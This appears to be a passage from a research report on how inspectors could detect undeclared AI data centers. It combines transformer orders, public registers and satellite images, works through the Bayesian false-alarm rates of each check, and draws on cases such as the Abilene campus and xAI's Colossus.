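Many of these transformers could still change sites. Projects must enter service within four calendar years of the year construction began, and permits or grid connections may delay some projects past that deadline. An investor told St. John that large developers can move transformers from delayed projects to others, or potentially sell them.

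A solar developer that buys a transformer from an unrelated developer can't count the seller's work toward its own start of construction. A data center doesn't need that work to count, so it might be willing to pay more for the same transformer and use it where the site connects to the grid. An inspector who had ruled out the original order as solar would then miss the data center. There is no public evidence that this happens often, but long waits for new transformers make such sales more attractive.

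### Foxtrot's "Safe Harbor Design J"

The label on Foxtrot's transformer probably comes from an earlier round of this kind of buying. "Safe-harboring" a project means securing a tax credit by meeting one of the IRS's tests for an early start. "Design J" sounds like one of a lettered series, so the developer, Invenergy, may have ordered transformers to several stock designs and later assigned one to Foxtrot.

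The timing fits this explanation. Nathan dated the drawing December 19, 2023, when the design was still preliminary and the number of cable circuits was undecided. Evergy, the utility that is buying the farm, didn't sign the contract until September 2024, according to *Direct Testimony of John Carlson* (2024). Early buying would also explain the transformer's unusually high rating for a 100 MW farm.

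But no public document explains the label, and the public version of Carlson's testimony omits many contract terms. Invenergy might have used the label for a design it intended to order later. The label can't refer to the July 2026 deadline, which Congress set in 2025, but it could refer to similar rules on the start of construction that the IRS has published since 2013.

Evergy now plans to add a 109 MW battery behind the Foxtrot solar farm's existing grid connection by late 2028, partly to provide energy for large customers (Carlson, 2026, *Direct Testimony of John Carlson*). The battery's power will also pass through a main transformer from 34.5 to 161 kV, but Carlson doesn't specify whether this is the solar farm's transformer or a new one. If it is the same one, a transformer that Invenergy may have bought before choosing a solar farm will also serve a battery.

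### The Abilene campus

Construction of the first substation at the AI campus near Abilene, Texas, began two years before work on the AI buildings. Mortenson, the contractor for the substations, started work on the 200 MW, 138 kV facility in May 2022 for Lancium, which is developing the campus. Crusoe builds the data centers there, Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses them.

Data Center Map's directory listing, *Crusoe Abilene Stargate Campus*, describes Lancium's campus as designed for uses including bitcoin mining, medical research and video production. The listing is undated, so it is weak evidence of what Lancium planned in 2022. Cleanview's *Stargate Abilene* describes Crusoe as a former cryptocurrency mining company, which also points toward mining. Epoch AI reports that land clearing for the first two AI buildings began around the end of May 2024.

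In the second half of 2024, Mortenson expanded the substation by moving in a main power transformer and other equipment from a nearby substation. Epoch AI judges that the expanded substation could power the first two buildings. Those buildings contain about 206 MW of computing equipment, which exceeds the original 200 MW even without counting cooling, so the relocated transformer was probably important. The site also has its own gas turbines.

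Mortenson started building a second substation, rated at 1 GW and 345 kV, in the second quarter of 2025. It energized the first transformer on December 19, 2025, and the whole substation by March 10, 2026. It could do this because three of the five main transformers were temporary units, installed before the permanent ones arrived. Mortenson expected to finish replacing them by October 2026. Epoch AI estimates that the third and fourth buildings were running by late May and all eight by November.

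Gas turbine orders can present the same problem as transformer orders. Cleanview reports that Crusoe ordered ten turbines from GE Vernova in December 2024 and 19 more in June 2025, totaling nearly 1 GW, without specifying where it would install them. Cleanview thinks most or all of them could be for Abilene, mainly because the total roughly matches the campus's planned capacity.

### What the orders would have suggested

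The dates of Abilene's transformer orders aren't public. The table is for a hypothetical observer who sees each new factory order, including its buyer and address, but has no satellite images, permits or news reports.

| Period | What happened | What the orders would suggest | Where that would be wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2022 | Lancium's site gets its first transformers | A 200 MW cryptocurrency mine or mixed computing site | The site later became an AI campus |
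| Second half of 2024 | A transformer arrives from a nearby substation | No change | Capacity grew while AI buildings were under construction |
| Before the permanent 345 kV units arrived | Someone orders five large transformers | A load of about 1 GW, probably for AI | Right about the use, but the site had full power before three of the units arrived |
| By March 2026 | Three temporary transformers start work | Nothing if they are used or rented, or a larger site if they are new | The site reached 1 GW early but didn't exceed it |
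| During 2026 | Permanent units replace them | An expansion, if the observer goes by delivery dates | Capacity stayed the same |
| After the replacement | The temporary units become available for other sites | They are still at Abilene | Another site could use them without a new order |

An observer who correctly infers a site's intended use from a transformer order can still be wrong about its use years later, because the same substation can supply cryptocurrency mining machines or AI chips. A conclusion that might have been reasonable in 2022 may no longer hold, so an inspector would have to check the site again whenever its tenant changed.

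Even the cryptocurrency clue depends on knowing that the transformers were for Lancium. Mortenson handled procurement, so its name might have been on the order instead. The *Database of Chinese-Manufactured Transformers and Equipment in the U.S. Energy Sector*, compiled by the advocacy group Secure the Grid, includes bills of lading that name Mortenson on transformers for Texas wind and solar projects. One wind farm transformer stepped 34.5 kV up to 345 kV, the same high-side voltage as Abilene's second substation. The database lists the owner of another Mortenson shipment as "indeterminate". An observer who knew this history could easily have assumed that an Abilene order was for another wind farm.

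The temporary transformers could also distort an estimate of the site's capacity. If one of the five main units is a spare and the other four can carry 1 GW, each must be rated at about 250 MVA or more. At 250 MVA each, the five main units total 1,250 MVA. Counting the three temporary units as well would give 2,000 MVA, which is 60% too high.

The large 345 kV order could still have given useful early warning. If the first of these units was new and took 80 to 120 weeks to arrive, the buyer must have ordered it between about September 2023 and June 2024 for it to start operating in December 2025. The order could have come as much as nine months before land clearing began for the AI buildings. Its size would also have suggested AI use before January 2025, when the companies announced the much larger Stargate project. But if the buyer took over someone else's slot, the original reservation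 might have listed a different company and site.

An inspector could follow transformers between sites by their serial numbers if owners had to report every sale and move. The records would need to include repair shops as well as factories, because some developers refurbish older transformers to use until new ones arrive, according to Reuters. Such a unit may have left its factory decades before anyone planned the site it now supplies.

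## How many false alarms remain after all the checks

An inspector with several weak clues needs a way to add them up. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, is simplest in its odds form:

$$\text{odds after the evidence} = \text{odds before} \times \text{likelihood ratio}.$$

Suppose 150 of 1,000 orders are for data centers, which is within the estimated US range of 10 to 20%. Before any test, the odds that an order is for a data center are 150 to 850, or 0.18. A test that flags 80% of data-center orders and 20% of the others has a likelihood ratio of 4 (80% divided by 20%). A flag therefore raises the odds to 0.71, a probability of 41%.

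Counting the orders gives the same answer. The test flags 120 of the 150 data-center orders and 170 of the other 850, so 120 of the 290 flags are correct.

### When the site sought is rare

Suppose the inspector is looking only for undeclared clusters, and 3 of the 1,000 orders are for them. With the same rates, the test flags on average 2.4 of these and 199 of the other 997, so only about 1 in 84 flagged orders is for an undeclared cluster.

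Even that estimate is optimistic, because most of the other 147 data-center orders look just like the three, so the test would flag 80% of them instead of 20%. That raises the number of flags back to 290, of which 1 in 121 is correct. If the inspector could use a complete list of declared data centers to rule them out, 172 flags would remain, of which 1 in 72 would be correct.

The table shows how the share of flags that are correct depends on the base rate and the test. Each test catches 80% of the orders it is meant to find.

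| Orders sought, out of 1,000 | Test flags 20% of the rest | 5% of the rest | 1% of the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 63% | 87% | 97% |
| 150 | 41% | 74% | 93% |
| 50 | 17% | 46% | 81% |
| 3 | 1.2% | 4.6% | 19% |

If only 3 orders in 1,000 matter, a test needs a likelihood ratio of 997/3, or about 330, for half its flags to be right, and nothing in a transformer's specification comes close to that. At that ratio, a test that catches 80% of the hidden orders would wrongly flag only two or three of the other 997.

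Fewer than 41% of the flags are for AI, because the specification can't separate AI from cloud computing. *AI climate trajectories shaped by growth, power choices and decarbonization* (Xie, Bistline and colleagues, 2026) inventories 9,946 data centers. By 2030, AI-oriented sites make up 4% of the facilities in the inventory but 29% of the power capacity. US AI capacity in the inventory grows from 9.2 GW in 2024 to 35.3 GW in 2030, or about 4.4 GW a year. At 1.5 MVA of intake transformers per megawatt, this growth would require 6.5 GVA a year, about 3% of the middle estimate of US demand.

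That figure is probably too low, because the inventory relies on public evidence and documented plans. If AI accounts for two thirds of new data-center capacity, the figure is 10%, and between 26 and 80 of the 290 flags (9 to 28%) would be for AI.

### Why the clues can't simply be multiplied

Multiplying the likelihood ratios for rating, voltage and batch size works only if the three features are independent within each group. Among data-center orders, knowing the voltage must not help predict the rating, and the same must hold among all other orders.

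Suppose 90 of the 150 data-center orders (60%) and 255 of the other 850 (30%) have a 34.5 kV low side, which gives a likelihood ratio of 2. Suppose also that 120 of the data-center orders and 340 of the others are for units between 50 and 300 MVA, which again gives a ratio of 2. Multiplying the ratios gives 4, which implies a 41% probability that an order with both features is for a data center. But if every 34.5 kV unit falls in that range of ratings, the rating adds no information once the voltage is known, because the orders with both features are the same 345 orders that have a 34.5 kV low side. Of these, 90 are for data centers, so the true probability is 26%.

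Real orders are probably close to this. Fault currents are a reason to avoid 34.5 kV units above about 300 MVA, so a 600 MW site at that voltage needs several, whether it is full of servers or solar panels. All three features largely measure the same thing, that the site moves a lot of power at medium voltage.

When clues are dependent, their combination can also be stronger evidence than multiplying their separate strengths would suggest. For example, a 34.5 kV low side is a weak clue that an order is for a data center, and so is Middle Tennessee Electric's name on the order. Together they are a good clue, because that utility's standard designs use other voltages.

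There are too few past orders with known uses to solve this by counting every combination of features. Ten yes-or-no features have 1,024 possible combinations, more than the number of orders in the example, so most combinations would appear once or never. An inspector would have to settle for a few simple rules and test them on orders that weren't used to choose them.

Xie and colleagues do something similar with the features of finished buildings, including power capacity, rack density and cooling. Their model learns which combinations are common among known AI sites, and they reduce these to threshold rules. They test each rule on companies the model has not seen and measure its enrichment, which is the share of known AI sites among the sites the rule selects, divided by the share in the whole test group. The 1,000-order test has an enrichment of 41/15, or about 2.7.

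Leaving out whole companies matters because companies repeat their designs. A transformer test tuned on Dominion's 84 MVA units would do better on Dominion's next order than on another company's. Xie and colleagues treat their model as a screen for promising candidates and don't claim it can sort AI sites from the rest.

### Crossing off the orders that registers explain

An inspector can also use public registers to match as many orders as possible to known projects, then examine the rest. In the United States, the Energy Information Administration (EIA) publishes a monthly list of existing and planned generators at grid-connected plants of 1 MW or more. Regional grid operators publish their queues of power projects waiting for a connection, as well as plans for new lines and substations. Orders for large customers are harder to match because grid operators often report those customers only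 as totals.

Combining such sources is practical. *Concentrated siting of AI data centers drives regional power-system stress* (2026) uses company filings, EIA data, a global power-plant database, OpenStreetMap and satellite images to describe AI data-center sites.

To count as a match, a planned project should account for the size of a transformer order as well as its delivery address. A planned 100 MW solar farm accounts for about 115 MVA of transformers, so if 336 MVA is on its way to the same site, 221 MVA is still unexplained. An inspector who accepted any nearby project as a match would clear far too many orders, especially since developers withdraw most projects in generator queues before building them.

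The table applies this method to the same 1,000 orders. It divides the 850 that aren't for data centers in proportion to the middle estimate of US demand. The match rates are guesses.

| Orders for | Number | Matched, good and poor records | Left, good records | Left, poor records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power stations, solar, wind and batteries | 340 | 90%, 70% | 34 | 102 |
| Replacement of old grid transformers | 300 | 60%, 20% | 120 | 240 |
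| Grid expansion and industry | 210 | 80%, 50% | 42 | 105 |
| Declared data centers | 147 | 90%, 60% | 15 | 59 |
| Undeclared clusters | 3 | 0%, 0% | 3 | 3 |
| **Total** | **1,000** | | **214** | **509** |

Between a fifth and a half of the orders stay unmatched. Replacements are the largest group, because a utility that swaps an old transformer for a similar one often has no reason to file a public plan. Some generation orders also remain, including transformers that developers bought to meet a tax deadline before choosing a site.

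Elimination improves the odds of finding an undeclared cluster from 1 in 333 to 1 in 71 with good records, or to 1 in 170 with poor ones. The specification test can improve them further, but by less than a factor of 4, its likelihood ratio. The test's 20% false-alarm rate is an average over all kinds of orders. It might flag 40% of replacement transformers for ordinary substations, which look much like intake units, but only 9% of the other orders that aren't for data centers. With good records, it would then flag 69 of the 214 remaining orders, and 1 flag in 29 would be right. If elimination and the specification test were independent, 1 flag in 22 would be right.

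### How complete the registers are

No public register lists nearly all data centers. Epoch AI's *AI Data Centers*, updated in August 2026, covers 75 sites, far fewer than the 391 AI-oriented facilities that Xie and colleagues expect by 2030. It gives the sites' power capacity, operators and construction timelines. A commercial database from 451 Research has more than 13,000 data centers, including cryptocurrency sites, according to a Princeton library page by Bordelon. Princeton's users may search it only for academic research.

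Small sites are the most likely to be missing. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI as saying that some data centers are too obscure to appear in news, rumors or existing databases, and that the many sites below 100 MW could together add up to significant AI capacity. A 90 MW site could easily need two large transformers.

Even when a site appears in a register, its use may be unknown. Xie and colleagues examined 451 candidate AI sites and found enough site-level evidence to confirm 181, or 40%. They left the rest unresolved instead of counting them as non-AI. An inspector likewise can't assume that an unmatched order is for an AI data center, because the register may be incomplete.

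Chip records show how far elimination can go with much better data. In their July 2026 study, Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, leaving 22% untraced. Some of those remaining chips are in China and others belong to smaller known companies, so they estimate that around a million have no known owner. At 1.2 kilowatts per chip, the figure for an H100, a million chips would draw about 1.2 GW. Even when the owner is known, the location may not be. Epoch AI's catalog of data centers, which covered only large sites, accounted for 15% of the chips.

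On-site power makes matching harder. Xie and colleagues project that on-site generators will supply 20% of the electricity for US AI data centers by 2030. In Texas, the documented on-site capacity is 5.3 GW, about half of the planned additions. If a campus with its own generators also connects to the grid, those generators may appear in EIA's list, and an inspector could mistake their transformers for those of an ordinary power station. The list may omit the generators if the campus stays off the grid.

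### Adding satellite images

A second source helps most when its errors have different causes from the first's. Koopmanschap and Barten treat satellite images and electricity records as independent, because a site disguised as an ordinary building may still draw an unusual amount of power. Images and transformer orders are less independent. If an inspector already has the order for a site's transformers, seeing the substation in an image adds little, because smelters and solar farms have substations too. Cooling equipment and rows of backup generators are better evidence. According to Epoch AI's *Methodology*, these and substations distinguish AI data centers in satellite images. Some AI sites lack backup generators, though. Microsoft's Fairwater, for example, has none for its AI chips.

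Koopmanschap and Barten estimate how detection depends on size, in H100 equivalents:

| Size | Power | What is visible outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chiller plants, unusual for a building of about 2,000 square meters |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 100 kW | A 12-meter container with ordinary air conditioning |

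They conclude that satellites can reliably find sites above 10 MW if nobody is hiding them. Cooling towers are a strong clue for small buildings because only 3% of US commercial buildings up to about 18,500 square meters have one. But 43% of larger buildings do, so at a big campus the inspector has to judge how much cooling there is, not just whether there is any.

The 10 MW limit is based mainly on a classifier that Joshua Clymer published in 2025. It recognized every data center above 10 MW in its sample and missed all four smaller ones, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten give neither the number of sites above 10 MW nor the share of other buildings that the classifier wrongly flagged. If there were 20 large sites, the true miss rate could still be up to 14%, at 95% confidence, even though the classifier missed none of them. If it wrongly flagged one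 large building in a thousand, a search of 100,000 such buildings would produce 100 false alarms. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that one analysis can't establish the smallest detectable size.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, by a trained imagery analyst, concludes that images are poorly suited to finding data centers from scratch and that automated detection remains mostly conceptual. This is hard to reconcile with Clymer's result, but part of the disagreement is probably that recognizing a data center in a given image is easier than searching a whole country for one. If a transformer order includes a delivery address, analysts can check images of that site instead of searching the country.

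A site that needs a 60 MVA transformer probably draws several times more than 10 MW, so images should work for nearly every site whose order an inspector could notice. But the twenty 6 MW sites that Scher and Thiergart describe would be too small for either images or transformer orders to reveal.

### What images showed at Ajman and Memphis

One of the two cases in the Federation of American Scientists' study is a 100 MW data center in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates, that the developer Khazna announced on October 15, 2024. Images from May 2024 already showed cleared ground and construction yards. A free satellite image taken the day before the announcement, with a resolution of only 10 meters, confirmed that work had begun.

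On April 21, 2025, Khazna reported that the steel structures were complete, but an image from April 3 shows that workers hadn't finished the foundations. The visible steelwork didn't near completion until August. Khazna first said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025, then moved completion of its first phase to December 2026. A transformer delivery date estimated from the first announcement would have been more than a year too early.

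The other case is xAI's Colossus in Memphis, where images show three substations. The local utility had published the capacities of two of them, 8 MW and a planned 150 MW. The third looked about as large as the 150 MW one, so the analyst inferred a similar capacity, which the utility's announcement of another 150 MW supported. An estimate from the cooling equipment was much less precise, at 200 to 500 MW for a site expected to have 300 MW. Aerial photographs from spring 2025 also showed 35 gas turbines, while xAI had permits for 15.

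Both cases began with a known address, so they show that inspectors can use images to check a site, but not that they can use them to find one. They also show that the check could fail in hot, dry countries such as the UAE, where substations may be indoors and an inspector looking for the transformers themselves might see only a roof.

Images are also unlikely to distinguish AI data centers from others, according to Scher and Thiergart. Infrared images might show that a building stays at a steady temperature all day because its chips are always running, but ordinary servers also run day and night.

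Timing is a bigger problem, because an image taken when the buyer orders the transformer may show an empty field. In the construction sequence that the Federation of American Scientists describes, cooling equipment and substations come just before commissioning. If a transformer takes three years to arrive and the building takes 18 months to construct, work on the site may not start until 18 months after the order, and a useful image may take longer. The warning is therefore least reliable soon after the order, when it is most valuable. An inspector could keep flagged addresses on a watch list and check free images of them until something changes.

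### After all three checks

Suppose the flagged sites are nearly finished, and an analyst recognizes 95% of data centers in images but mistakes 5% of other sites for data centers. The table shows the expected number of the three undeclared clusters remaining after each check.

| | Good records | Poor records |
|---|---|---|
| Orders left after matching | 214 | 509 |
| Flagged by the specification test | 69 | 164 |
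| Still look like data centers in images | 16 | 53 |
| Undeclared clusters among these | 2.3 | 2.3 |
| Share of remaining flags that are right | 1 in 7 | 1 in 23 |

When records are good, checking images rules out nearly all the substations and factories. Of the 14 remaining false alarms, 11 are data centers that their owners declared but the inspector failed to match to a declaration. Sharper images won't rule these out, because they are data centers.

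If an agreement required owners to declare every large data center, including those that don't run AI, about five flags would remain with good records for everything else, and nearly half of them would be correct. With poor records, eight would remain, and more than a quarter would be correct. Better declarations could therefore help an inspector more than a better transformer test.

All of this assumes honest specifications, but a buyer who wants to stay hidden can make an order look ordinary. Koopmanschap and Barten also conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately concealed sites with the equivalent of 10,000 to 100,000 H100s.

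### What a false alarm costs

How many false alarms an inspector can tolerate depends on what happens after a flag. Following it up is worthwhile if

$$p > \frac{C}{V},$$

where $p$ is the probability that the flag is right, $C$ is the cost of the next step and $V$ is the value of finding the site.

According to the Federation of American Scientists, a recent high-resolution image costs from hundreds to several thousand dollars. At $2,000 each, checking 84 flags to find one undeclared cluster costs $168,000, a tiny fraction of the cost of a large AI data center. Imaging a solar farm by mistake also doesn't disturb its owner, who will never know about it. If an inspection cost $500,000, which is only a guess, 84 of them would cost $42 million.

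Besides costing money, inspections can expose commercial or military secrets, and the host government may see each one as an accusation. Baker and colleagues note that the Chemical Weapons Convention authorizes "challenge inspections" of suspected violations, but no state has ever carried one out. A system that needed 84 such inspections to find one cluster would therefore have little chance of working, even if every member had agreed to it.

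Baker and colleagues suggest that a verifier respond to ambiguous findings in steps. It could first ask for clarification, then investigate particular sites or organizations, then use more intrusive methods. In extreme cases, it could demand that a state switch off some or all of its AI clusters during the investigation, though the economic cost could be high. For transformer orders, a request for clarification could resolve many ambiguous findings, because a utility can usually show which old transformer a new one is replacing, and a factory owner can show the building plans. The answers would also account for many of the replacement orders that public registers don't explain.

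Suppose an agreement allowed five inspections a year. If the inspector chose sites using only the specification test, which is correct for 1 in 84 of the sites it flags, they would find an undeclared cluster about once every 17 years. If they also had good records and satellite images, they would find about two every three years. If owners also had to declare every large data center, five inspections would cover all the remaining flags, which would include on average 2.3 of the three undeclared clusters.
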